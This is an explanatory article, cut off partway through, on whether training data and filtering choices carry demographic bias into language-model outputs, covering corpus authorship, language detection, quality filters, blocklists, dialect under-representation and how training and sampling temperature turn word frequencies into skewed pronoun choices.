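# Does Training Data Carry Demographic Bias into AI Outputs, and Do Developers' Demographics Matter?

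## What demographic bias means and how a language model is trained

A large language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and it learns those probabilities from a very large body of text, its training corpus. Some groups wrote far more of that text than others, and some appear in it far more often. Demographic bias in a model is a systematic difference in how it represents, describes, speaks for or treats groups that share a trait such as gender, race, religion, age or nationality. One common explanation for the bias is the corpus, and another is the people who build the models.

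Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a short story about a doctor without specifying the doctor's name or gender. The story will probably need a "he", "she" or "they" within a sentence or two. The user did not supply the pronoun, so it came from how the model was made.

Older and newer models answer this kind of request very differently. *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026) counted 27 men and 13 women in 40 stories about doctors written by GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. For *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025), Chen, Zhan and colleagues asked models for stories about 106 occupations. GPT-2 XL, from 2019, made 82 percent of its main characters men, while ten newer models mostly made between 65 and just over 80 percent of theirs women.

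The skew can also change over several stages of a single model's training. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) gave the same 15 jobs, including doctor, to four successive versions of one model, OLMo 3, and had each version fill in the worker's gender. Compared with the first version, the odds of a woman were 2.31 times as high in the second, 2.77 times as high in the third and 3.14 times as high in the fourth. An odds ratio of 3.14 would turn an even split into about 76 percent women.

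### Four forms of demographic bias

"Bias" has no settled meaning in this literature. *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (2025), a paper on Spanish and Catalan bias tests, says the usual definitions are often imprecise or inconsistent. It borrows one from a 2024 survey, which defines bias as unequal treatment between social groups that arises from historical and structural asymmetries of power. That definition includes a cause, which is awkward when the cause is in dispute. Defining bias as "a systematic difference" leaves the cause open and covers four forms.

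Under-representation means that a group appears less often than a stated baseline or, in the extreme case, not at all. For example, none of the 22 models in the *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) produced a neopronoun (a newer gender-neutral pronoun such as "xe") unless the prompt already contained one.

A stereotyped association is a learned link between a group and a trait, role or topic. *Exposing the Unsaid* (2026) tested Apertus-8B, an openly released model, by having it complete a sentence about what a new graduate wants to become, with common female and male first names swapped in. "Nurse" and "teacher" were among the most likely continuations for female names, while "doctor" leaned towards male names by 59.3 to 40.7 percent. Some researchers reserve the word "stereotype" for negative beliefs, but there is a case for the wider sense. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory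 Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) points out that even a factually accurate stereotype can do harm, because constantly repeating the link reinforces an existing hierarchy.

Viewpoint skew means a model's answers match some groups' opinions more closely than others'. For example, answers that always support a later retirement age may match the views of most office workers but few builders. Default style is the dialect, register and phrasing a model uses when the user doesn't specify any.

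A single story about a doctor can contain all four. The doctor is a man, the nurse is a woman, the plot takes a side on private medicine, and everyone speaks standard American English.

These forms describe outputs, not the harm that outputs cause. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) sorts that harm into representational (how a group appears), allocational (who gets the job or the loan) and quality of service (for whom the system works well). A skewed pronoun in a story and a skewed shortlist of job applicants may come from the same learned association but cause vastly different amounts of harm.

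Researchers test for bias in two main ways, and *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) classifies the field's tests by which one they use. The first is to give the model an open prompt and analyse the response, as with the doctor story, to see whom the model puts in the role. The second, a paired test or audit, compares near-identical inputs that differ only in a demographic cue, such as "The doctor asked the nurse to help her" and the same sentence with "him". This shows whether the model treats people differently when the input indicates their gender. A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

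### From training corpus to assistant

Developers collect text, much of it from the web, and filter out what the filters' designers consider worthless or unsafe. Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, follows. The model receives a passage and predicts the next piece of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the piece that actually came next slightly more probable. OLMo 7B, an earlier relative of OLMo 3, went through 2.46 trillion pieces this way. If "he" follows "the doctor said" more often than "she" does in the training text, a model makes fewer errors by giving "he" the higher probability. This is the basic way a frequency in the text becomes a tendency in the model.

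The result is a base model, which does little besides continue text. When Gadhia and colleagues tested one, they had to supply the opening of a narrative, ending in "The doctor is", because they could not simply tell the model to write about a doctor.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, and in OLMo 3 it has three steps. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on about 2.1 million pairs of example requests and answers. Direct preference optimization uses pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as better, and shifts probability towards the better one. The last step is reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. Some developers add a "mid-training" stage between pretraining and post-training. Other developers' post-training methods differ in detail, and many include written guidelines on how the assistant should behave.

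People enter this process at five points:

- authors, whose text puts men or women in the role of doctor
- designers of filters, who settle which authors' text survives
- raters, who write example answers or judge the model's answers (another AI model now does part of this work in many projects)
- engineers, who choose the mix of sources, the training method and the settings with which the model runs
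- company leaders, who decide what to build, what to spend on correcting a skew and when to release

Some people on this list can affect the model's pronouns much more directly than others. An author's "he" can enter the corpus verbatim, while a chief executive's gender or nationality can affect the doctor story only through decisions that other people carry out. Proof that the corpus matters would therefore not show whether the leaders' demographics matter.

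### The choice of baseline

Whether an output counts as biased depends on what it is compared with. In a hypothetical example, a model writes 1,000 stories about doctors, 400 of them about women, and women make up 30 percent of the doctors in its training corpus. The stories have a larger share of women than the corpus, but about the same share as the American workforce, where women made up 40.9 percent of physicians in 2024, according to Data USA, a website that compiles public statistics.

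| Baseline | Women in the baseline | Women in the stories | Difference | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 40% | −10 points | Women under-represented |
| US physicians, 2024 | 40.9% | 40% | −0.9 points | Close match |
| Training corpus (invented) | 30% | 40% | +10 points | Women over-represented |

The stories are the same in every row. Only the bottom row is relevant to bias amplification, which is an imbalance in the output that is larger than the one in the data. In that row, the model reduced the imbalance from 70–30 in the corpus to 60–40 in the stories. If only 200 of the stories had been about women, the model would have amplified the imbalance.

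Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, measured women's share in 220 occupations in the US workforce, in Dolma (the corpus of OLMo 7B) and in the model's own text. Only 28 of the occupations appeared more often with female than with male terms in Dolma, and women's share there was lower than in the workforce. Their share was slightly lower still in the base model's text, while a version with further post-training over-represented women in most occupations. The base model looks badly skewed compared with labour statistics, but it looks like a fairly faithful copy of its corpus with a small distortion of its own. Testing whether data carries bias into outputs requires the comparison with the corpus, because labour statistics cannot separate what the model added from what the text already contained.

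The labour figures do not show what the share ought to be. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) call them "a descriptive baseline rather than a normative ideal", and Gadhia and colleagues likewise treat them as a reference point, not a target. The figures are also rough. They come from one country, record only two genders, and use job categories that do not always fit. For example, Gadhia and colleagues had to use "Managers, all other" to find a workforce share for "entrepreneur".

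A single average can also hide a stereotype. In the stories that Chen and colleagues collected, women were over-represented compared with both labour statistics and people's ratings of how male each job seems. Yet every model's ranking of occupations from most female to most male was closer to the ranking based on those ratings than to the one based on the workforce. The difference was sometimes slight (for GPT-4o, 0.57 against 0.54 on a scale where 1 means an identical order), and the ratings date from 2003, so this is not strong evidence. Even so, a model can add women to every job while leaving mechanics the most male and secretaries the most female. Van der Linden and colleagues therefore estimate, for each group, both a shift that applies across occupations and a slope that shows whether the gaps between occupations have widened or narrowed.

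### Three grades of evidence

"The data caused it" can rest on evidence of very different strength.

The weakest grade of evidence is a correlation between corpus and output. Thaler and colleagues found a strong one for their base model, with occupations that had more female terms in Dolma also having more women in the generated text. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested over 780 saved snapshots of models in training and, for a subset, compared each model's preference for stereotyped sentences with how often the relevant words occur together in its corpus. The two were unrelated at the start of training, but a relationship had appeared by step 2,000 and it persisted. This fits the idea that the model learns the association from the text, but a correlation cannot rule out that some other property of the same text causes the bias. The correlation also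 does not always appear. The speech-translation models in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) did not closely follow the gender that each term most often had in their training data.

Predicting a model's output from corpus counts is better evidence than a plain correlation, because it gives the size of the link. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the perceived gender of people in a web collection of about 400 million captioned images. For each of more than 2,000 words, such as "sailor" or "client", they computed the share of women in the matching pictures. A straight line through those shares accounted for roughly 60 to 70 percent of the variation in gender bias in two kinds of model, CLIP, which matches images with text, and Stable Diffusion, which generates images. Something else must explain the remaining 30 to 40 percent. However,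 the researchers tested the line on the same words they had fitted it to, which makes the figure just the correlation squared (0.80 becomes 0.64), so it adds less to a plain correlation than it seems to. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words occurred with people who were not white.

The strongest evidence comes from changing the data and training again. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) took OLMo 2 at an early point in pretraining and found professions for which it handled the stereotyped pronoun better than the other. They swapped the pronouns' gender in the next batch of documents that mentioned those professions, then repeated that stretch of training from the same starting point, with every other document in the same order. The gap shrank in both a smaller and a larger model, for stereotypically male and female professions alike.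 Nadkarni and colleagues count this as a causal effect because a controlled change in the data was followed by a measurable change in behaviour, but they say it need not be the only cause.

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) describes a similar experiment covering all of pretraining, with very small models. For every sentence with a gendered word, the researchers added a copy with the gender flipped, which enlarged the corpus by about 59 percent. Bias fell clearly, but it fell only a little when they instead added the same number of randomly chosen duplicate sentences. This suggests that the reduction came mainly from balancing gender, not from adding text. Both experiments concern gender and neither involves a finished assistant, so the results may not apply to other demographic biases or to finished assistants.

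Most studies report only correlations because researchers lack access to the materials they would need to go further. Predicting outputs from counts requires the corpus. Running the experiment of Nadkarni and colleagues also requires saved snapshots of the model, the internal state of the training procedure at each snapshot, the exact order of the documents and enough computing power to train again. A few open projects, such as OLMo and Pythia, publish the corpus and training records. The makers of the leading commercial assistants do not, so researchers who study those assistants have to correlate outputs with a stand-in for the training data. Van der Linden and colleagues used labour statistics for GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 and two other models. *StereoTales* (2026), a study of 23 models in several languages, used each language's share of pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and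 found no significant correlation with the number of harmful associations. This may mean that a language's share of the training data has little effect on that number, or only that Common Crawl is a poor stand-in for the data the models were trained on.

The causal evidence therefore comes from small open models. The largest model that Yahia and colleagues examined has 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the largest in the pronoun experiment has 7 billion. Commercial models probably learn from text in much the same way, since they are also first trained to predict the next word, but this remains an inference for any particular assistant.

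## Who writes the training text and whom the filters remove

If a model copies frequencies from its corpus, it matters who wrote the corpus and what its builders removed. Suppose a nurse in Manila writes a blog in English with some Tagalog mixed in. For a model to learn from one of her posts, a crawler has to find the page, a language detector has to score it as English, and the page has to pass a quality filter and often a list of banned words. The builders also remove duplicates and decide how much weight each source gets. A New York newspaper article goes through the same steps but has better odds at most of them.

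### Who writes online

Most web pages do not record the writer's gender or race, so nobody has a reliable demographic breakdown of who wrote any large corpus. Kuntz and Silva (2023), in *Who Authors the Internet?*, estimated that women wrote 26.5 percent of the training data of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. OpenAI had disclosed little beyond the kinds of source it used, so they extrapolated from small samples and what they call "vaguely educated guesses". The estimate is less precise than its decimal point suggests, and it supports little more than the conclusion that women probably wrote well under half of that text.

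Demographic figures for individual sources are older and mostly count users or staff rather than authors. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) compiles several of these figures for sources that corpus builders tend to treat as good writing.

| Source | Figure | Year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 71% of users male, 59% aged 18 to 29 | 2016 | Users share links to pages that other people wrote |
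| US newsrooms | Racial minorities 17% of staff and 13% of leaders, against 37% of the population | 2018 | Counts jobs, not published words |
| US book publishing | Black people 5% of the industry | 2020 | Counts the industry's workforce, not the authors in a corpus |

Reddit's young, male readership influences training data more by selecting text than by writing it. OpenAI built GPT-2's corpus from web pages whose links had received at least three upvotes on Reddit. In OpenWebText, a public replica of that corpus, 1 percent of the 311,000 web domains supplied 75 percent of the documents, and the four largest were professional news outlets: the BBC, the *Guardian*, the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*.

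Gururangan and colleagues cite a lasting gender imbalance among Wikipedia's editors, a shortage of rural editors and a small core of people who write most of the content. Wikipedia's coverage is also skewed. Of the ten people English Wikipedia mentions most, seven are US presidents and the only woman is Queen Victoria.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) is the largest attempt to find out who is behind ordinary websites. It uses what owners wrote about themselves on the "about" pages of 10.3 million sites. Three quarters of the sites belonged to organisations. Among the individual owners, jobs in arts, design, entertainment and media were the most common. Most of the sites whose location the researchers could identify were American or British. The researchers did not try to record race or gender, which few people state on such pages and a program would often guess wrongly.

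### Crawling and language identification

Many corpora begin with Common Crawl, which lists the training data of T5, Falcon, Pythia and BLOOM among its derivatives. In its 2026 statistics, 29.7 percent of pages are on European web domains, 8.9 percent are on Asian ones and 0.61 percent are on African ones. Africa's share was 0.03 percent in 2009. But 45 percent of pages are on .com or .net domains, which sites anywhere can use. North America's share is only 1.6 percent, presumably because most American sites use those endings.

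*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) audited C4, a corpus that Google researchers made from the April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot, and found that 51.3 percent of a sample of its pages were hosted in the United States. For every 1,000 American pages, there were 34 from India, 1 from the Philippines, 0.6 from Pakistan and 0.3 from Nigeria, although each of those countries has tens of millions of English speakers. The true gap is probably smaller, because a blog written in Manila but hosted on an American server counts as American.

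English is the most common language on the web, but estimates of its share vary with the counting method. W3Techs (2026), which surveys web technology, found English on 49.7 percent of websites whose language it could identify. OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism* estimates that only about 20 percent of web pages are in English and 19 percent in Chinese. Both figures describe the web rather than a training corpus. Common Crawl says that its own data "has always been biased towards English content". Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated compilation of Common Crawl's language statistics, lists Gujarati, which has about 65 million native speakers, at 0.0127 percent of pages in one 2026 crawl. Skrenta (2026) reported in *Q2 2026 Update* that the foundation behind Common Crawl is working on language identification and on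 languages that tend to be underrepresented in large datasets.

Builders of English corpora then discard pages that a language detector scores too low for English. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), this step left 28.2 percent of the text in a web collection. Most of the discarded text is presumably in other languages, as intended, but some is English. Lucy and colleagues ran four detectors on the websites they studied and found that one, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Part of the difference comes from subject matter, since many of the East Asian sites sell equipment and list product specifications. Asian pages still had the lowest English scores after the researchers controlled for topic and length.

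They saw two reasons in the passages the detectors had rejected. Some passages were in English but full of local names, and others were in a second language. Detectors usually score a whole document at once, so the nurse's Tagalog sentences can cause her English ones to be removed too. What gets removed also depends on the threshold. C4 required a score of 0.99, while other projects accepted 0.5. Lucy and colleagues started from pages that had already passed a threshold of 0.5, so their figures leave out the English pages that detectors misjudge most badly.

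### Quality filters and the weighting of sources

OpenAI filtered GPT-3's web text for quality with a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. The classifier learned from examples which words and phrases distinguish text OpenAI considered good (Wikipedia, books and pages with Reddit upvotes) from ordinary web text. It then scored every other page by its resemblance to the good examples, and pages with higher scores were more likely to enter the corpus.

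To see whose writing scores well, Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. The articles are all one kind of writing, and each school's postcode links it to census data. Schools in richer, more educated and more urban areas scored higher. Each effect was small. Scores were one percentage point higher where home values were double, or where the share of adults with degrees was 17 points higher. But these advantages tend to occur together. The study's coefficients imply that a school in a fully urban county where 60 percent of adults have degrees and homes cost $800,000 would score about 12 points higher than one in a fully rural county where 20 percent have degrees and homes cost $100,000.

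Those demographic factors explained only 14 percent of the variation between schools. Among opinion pieces, subject matter made a much larger difference. A piece entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points above one about food. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. The filter gave reliable and unreliable news outlets similar scores, so a high score did not indicate accuracy.

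Lucy and colleagues tested a wider range of filters and also found that topic usually mattered more than geography. A filter can therefore change a group's share of the text without detecting anything about the group, because its members tend to write about different topics. When the researchers kept only the top-scoring tenth of pages, a filter modelled on Reddit-linked text kept 43 percent of those by game developers. When they removed the bottom tenth, a filter modelled on Wikipedia removed 20 percent of pages whose owners called themselves "momma". This is only weak evidence that filters reduce women's share of the text, because two of the language detectors were unusually likely to keep pages by people who called themselves "mummy".

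Almost every filter removed a larger share of organisations' pages than of private individuals', although the researchers had predicted the opposite because organisations can afford editors. Simple rules from DeepMind's Gopher model, which check length, repetition and common English words, removed 28.3 percent of organisations' pages and 25.9 percent of individuals'. The same rules removed 26 percent of pages from Northern Europe, 29 percent from South-eastern Asia and 31 percent from Eastern Asia.

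Deduplication removes repeated pages or passages. It must change each kind of site's share of the text somewhat, because some kinds contain more repetition, as organisations' pages did in *AboutMe*. Lucy and colleagues did not test deduplication, and its demographic effect is largely unknown. Deduplication and the quality filter together reduced GPT-3's Common Crawl text from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes, little more than 1 percent of its original size.

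Developers then weight the remaining sources, which determines how often the model trains on each. According to Dodge and colleagues, filtered Common Crawl text made up 60 percent of GPT-3's training data, Reddit-linked pages 22 percent, two collections of books 8 percent each and Wikipedia 3 percent. Reddit users' votes therefore directly selected more than a fifth of the mix and influenced the rest through the quality filter.

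### Blocklists

The builders of C4 used a cruder filter, a blocklist. They discarded any page that contained a word from a public list of "bad" words that was originally written to keep rude suggestions out of a search box. Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version built without this step. The blocklist removed about 8 percent of documents but 21 percent of the text, since a long page is more likely to contain a listed word.

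Dodge and colleagues could not identify who wrote each document, so they used a program that estimates which variety of English a text most resembles. The blocklist removed 42 percent of documents in African American English and 32 percent in what the program calls Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 percent in White-aligned English. One reason for the gap is that some listed words are slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed and uses without offence. In the finished corpus, 97.8 percent of documents were White-aligned and 0.07 percent were African American English.

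The blocklist also removed text about minorities, whoever wrote it. Documents containing terms for sexual orientation, such as "gay" and "bisexual", were more likely to be removed than those containing any other identity terms the researchers checked. The researchers read 50 of the removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and found that 22 percent and 36 percent, respectively, were neither offensive nor sexual. Some of these were about same-sex marriage. Only about 31 percent of all the removed pages fell into clusters that were largely sexual. Other clusters covered medicine, science and law.

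Most of the shortage of African American English in C4 arose before the blocklist was applied, because of what people had put on the web, what the crawler had found or what the other filters had removed. Restoring the 42 percent that the blocklist removed would raise the dialect's share of C4 from 0.07 to only about 0.12 percent.

### African American Language in twelve corpora

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) extended this audit to 12 open corpora. The paper uses the name African American Language for the variety of English that many, though not all, Black Americans speak. This variety has its own grammar. For example, "he be driving" describes a habit, and "he at home" needs no "is". The paper compares it with White Mainstream English, the variety common on Wikipedia.

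To find African American Language, they used the same program as Dodge and colleagues and counted a document if African American Language was the program's most likely label for it. Other researchers had trained the program on 60 million tweets by matching the tweets' locations to census data on race. Excluding one corpus that keeps only educational pages, the share of documents counted ranged from 0.007 percent in RedPajama to 0.18 percent in RedPajama-v2, a later, lightly filtered collection. It was 0.12 percent in Dolma, the training corpus for OLMo 7B.

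Three native speakers trained in linguistics then judged 1,054 of the texts from C4, and their judgments showed that the count was too high. They found features of the dialect in 44.7 percent of the texts to which the program had given a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23 percent of those to which it had given more than 0.9. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The program may also miss genuine examples, especially in long documents that are mostly in another variety, so the true share is uncertain.

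The judges thought that 51 percent of the C4 texts with features of the dialect were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of those did not seem to be written by a human, and others were company accounts imitating the dialect to sell something or forum posts that exaggerated it. Some texts were in other varieties, such as Hawaiian Creole. About 12 percent of the documents the program picked out of C4 shared a run of eight word pieces with hip-hop lyrics. That figure could be too high, because a run that short will sometimes match by chance, or too low, because the researchers' collection of lyrics was incomplete. Lyrics are part of Black culture, but they are a poor guide to how people talk to a doctor or a chatbot.

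The judges also rated 24.5 percent of the texts that remained in C4 as reinforcing stereotypes and 28.9 percent as inappropriate for a model to produce. They barely agreed with one another on either question, so these figures reflect personal views more than a measured property of the corpus. A model that learns the dialect from these texts may learn a caricature of it, and adding more such text would not help.

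Deas and colleagues then ran 16 automated filters on documents from RedPajama-v2, half in each variety. Thirteen, including the filters for language and toxicity, gave White Mainstream English the higher average score. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good text, which is surprising because Wikipedia contains little of the dialect.

This result is weaker than it looks. The researchers selected documents to which the program gave a probability of at least 0.8, but in C4 fewer than a third of such documents had shown any feature of the dialect. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, many of the filters were rejecting lists of keywords, as they should. The African American Language documents were also shorter, averaging 510 words against 785, and Lucy and colleagues found that nearly all such filters give longer pages higher scores. The C4 audit depends on the same program, so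 it has the same problem. Its conclusion does have some independent support, because a different tool, which looks for 17 grammatical constructions instead of typical words, found the dialect's features less often after the blocklist was applied than before.

In another test, on text known to be in the dialect, 11 of the 16 filters scored transcripts of natural conversation higher than lyrics or tweets. Few such transcripts are online, so Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters, which is consistent with the calculation for C4.

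### Text about a group

How much of a corpus a group writes may not match how often or how favourably the corpus mentions that group. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) studied whose mentions filters remove. They took five samples of about 100,000 English documents each from an August 2024 crawl, found the names of people, and looked up each person's gender and origin in a database of 10.8 million people drawn mainly from Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister project. They then applied seven filters and counted the mentions that each removed. They use "post-colonial" to mean, roughly, people from formerly colonised countries and from minorities such as African Americans.

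| Share of mentions removed | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist, as in C4 | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier, as in Dolma | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Quality filter modelled on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter modelled on OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Women lost most under all five filters for detecting harmful text, and men lost most under both quality filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier emphasise the first result and conclude that filtering makes women's under-representation worse, but their data seem to support a milder conclusion. Women accounted for 21.5 percent of mentions before any filtering. The blocklist lowers that to about 21.2 percent, while the OpenWebText filter raises it to about 24.7 percent. A corpus that passes through both kinds of filter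 could easily have a larger share of women than the raw web. Women's low share before filtering contributes more to their under-representation than any of the seven filters does.

Part of the extra removal of women is also deliberate, since the most common occupation among the Western women whom the harm filters removed was pornographic actor. The test covers only people prominent enough to be in the database, where men and Westerners outnumber everyone else, so its results may not hold for unnamed nurses and mothers. Lucy and colleagues also cite a 2024 study of captioned images by Hong and others, in which a common filter excluded LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates.

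How the remaining text describes people is separate from how often it mentions them. In *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025) searched more than 3 million English documents from Common Crawl for 97 words that can denote a group, such as "Asian", "blind" or "Muslim". They used one classifier to discard uses that didn't refer to a group, such as "blind date". A second classifier labelled the sentence's regard, meaning whether it presents the group positively, neutrally or negatively.

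Among racial and ethnic groups, "white" had the largest share of sentences labelled negative, at over 20 percent, often alongside words such as "supremacist" and "racists". White authors are probably over-represented in this text, so the group that writes the most can also be described the most negatively when it is named. A likely reason is that writers seldom mention that someone is white unless race is the subject, as in a report of a racist attack. The figure is also limited because it excludes favourable sentences about white people that don't mention their race. The labels come from another language model, Mixtral, and may carry its biases.

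Udagawa and colleagues also tried to rebalance the text by discarding negative sentences until they made up at most 1 percent of the sentences about each group. The chance of finding "supremacist" in a sentence about white people fell to 19 percent of its earlier level, and the chance of finding "terrorist" in a sentence about Arabs fell to 46 percent of its earlier level. They did not train a model on the rebalanced text, so the effect on a model's outputs is untested.

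Which outlets a corpus draws on, and how heavily, also affects how it portrays a group, even if the group's own members wrote none of the text. Dodge and colleagues found that 73.2 percent of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" in C4 were positive, compared with 65.7 percent near "Arab". The gap was smaller in *New York Times* articles and absent in those from Al Jazeera.

### Filtering in 2025 and 2026

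Corpus builders still use most of these methods but apply some of them less strictly. *From Data to Device* (2026), which presents a small German-first model, describes filtering by web address and by the same list of bad words as C4. The word filter discards a text only when the proportion of listed words is too high, so one word no longer removes a whole page. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a corpus of openly licensed text, uses a language detector to remove non-English pages and a quality classifier with a threshold so low that it should catch only obvious noise.

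Many projects now define quality with a written description of good text rather than by resemblance to Wikipedia. For *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), an Arabic project, human annotators labelled samples as high or low quality according to written criteria. Other projects have a language model judge quality, a practice that *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* describes. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) selected German text for coherence, factual density and "pedagogical clarity", and found that several passes over a small, strictly filtered set trained better models than one pass over a larger, less strictly filtered set.

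Criteria like these don't mention any group, but they can filter out everyday speech, which rarely reads like a textbook. Of the corpora Deas and colleagues measured, FineWeb-Edu, a version of FineWeb that keeps only highly educational pages, had the lowest share of African American Language, at 0.0009 percent. FineWeb itself had 0.03 percent, over thirty times as much. The detector's errors affect both figures, but they would have to differ greatly between the two corpora to explain the gap.

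Other recent work weakens the case for such strict filtering. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) concludes that quality filters are mainly useful for removing bad text at scale, and that small "high-quality" sets lack the diversity that pretraining needs. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* found pretraining "surprisingly resilient" to text that standard filters would reject. If that holds for the largest models, developers could keep far more writing by people outside the favoured sources without making their models worse.

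It is hard to check whether they do so. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers now disclose less about filtering than they did a few years ago. For example, they found no mention in the DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2 reports of a strategy for filtering harmful text out of the pretraining data.

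## How frequencies in the data become bias in the model

Whatever text survives the filters changes the model one prediction at a time. At each step of pretraining, the training procedure computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next, and adjusts the model to make the loss smaller. For a corpus of N pieces, the total loss is

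−[ln p(piece 1) + ln p(piece 2 | piece 1) + … + ln p(piece N | all earlier pieces)]

where the vertical bar means "given". The model with the smallest loss is the one that gives the whole corpus the highest probability, so statisticians call this method maximum likelihood.

Suppose that "the doctor said that" appears 100 times in a corpus, followed 70 times by "he" and 30 times by "she". If the model gives "he" the probability p and "she" the rest, these passages add

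−[70 ln p + 30 ln(1 − p)]

to the loss. The sum is smallest where 70/p = 30/(1 − p), which means p = 0.7. The average loss per passage is then 0.61. It is 0.69 for a model that treats the two pronouns as equally likely, and 0.76 for one that gives "he" 90 percent. Training therefore moves the model towards the frequency in the corpus from both directions. A model that evened out the imbalance would have a higher loss, but so would a model that exaggerated it, so any bias amplification needs another explanation.

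Most phrases appear too rarely for a model to learn each one separately. The model uses the same internal numbers in many contexts, so training on "the doctor said that" also changes what it predicts after "the surgeon explained that".

### Temperature and other sampling settings

A program chooses words using the model's probabilities, and its settings can widen an imbalance that the model copied exactly from the data. One common setting is the temperature, T. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5, it squares the probabilities, so 0.7 for "he" becomes 0.49 and 0.3 for "she" becomes 0.09. Rescaling then gives "he" a probability of 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84.5 percent. If the program always chooses the most likely word, it uses "he" for every doctor.

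| Setting | "He" 70% in the model | "He" 90% in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 60.4% | 75.0% |
| Temperature 1 | 70.0% | 90.0% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 77.0% | 95.8% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 84.5% | 98.8% |
| Always the likeliest word | 100% | 100% |

Another setting, top-p, keeps only the most likely words whose combined probability reaches a limit, such as 0.9. If "he" and "she" are the only candidates, with probabilities of 70% and 30%, top-p keeps both and their probabilities don't change. If the probabilities are 92% and 8%, "he" reaches the limit alone, so the model never chooses "she".

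Sampling settings can have a modest effect on longer text. Thaler and colleagues generated text from OLMo 7B and two post-trained versions of it at temperatures of 1 and 0.7, with a top-p of 0.9, and with a limit of the 40 most likely words. The sampling setting and the wording of the prompt accounted for less than 3 percent of the variation in women's share of the output. This suggests that the settings were not the main source of the skew, though they could still have shifted women's share by several percentage points, because that share probably varies far more between occupations than between settings.

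### Context and indirect links

The 70 percent in the example applies to only one context, and the probability differs in others. A corpus in which most doctors are men still contains many passages about women who are doctors, and the model learns from those too. The most likely pronoun after "the doctor had just returned from maternity leave, and" is probably "she". A model that defaults to "he" can still have learned the less common pattern well, and a few words in the prompt can be enough to make it use that pattern.

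The wording of a prompt can affect the gender of the people in generated images even when it doesn't mention gender. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, gave Stable Diffusion several prompts for the same job. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly images of men, while "a photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly images of women. Testing only one of these prompts would give a misleading picture of what the model has learned about attorneys.

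A model can also link two words through a third. Suppose a corpus never puts a pronoun near "phlebotomist" (someone who draws blood) but uses the word in the same kinds of sentence as "nurse". The model will represent the two words similarly, and it will probably favour "she" after both. Counting how often "phlebotomist" and "she" appear together would miss the cause, because the count would be zero. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (Hansen, Andersen and colleagues, 2024) suggests that something similar may happen with illness. Text may link a racial group with poverty and poverty with a disease, while rarely mentioning the group and the disease together.

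Nadkarni and colleagues measured how much direct co-occurrence explains what a model learns, though they studied facts rather than bias. They picked facts that OLMo 2 had only just learned, such as the capital of a country. They then retrained the model from the previous snapshot, replacing every document that mentioned both the country and its capital. Accuracy on those facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above what a model would score by always guessing the most common answer. Learning stopped completely only when they replaced every document that mentioned either name, up to 44 percent of the text.

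The rest of the learning could have come from earlier text, from chains of documents that connect the two names, or from words with similar meanings. In the reverse experiment, the researchers moved documents that mentioned both names to an earlier point in training, and the model learned more of the facts early, but not all of them. If stereotypes work like facts, counting direct co-occurrences will capture an important cause but leave a lot unexplained.

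### Counting people in 400 million images

In the largest attempt to measure the link between data and model, Girrbach and colleagues downloaded the captioned images in LAION-400M that were still available, about 376 million. A detection program drew 277 million boxes around people in these images, and about 200 million of them were large enough to label.

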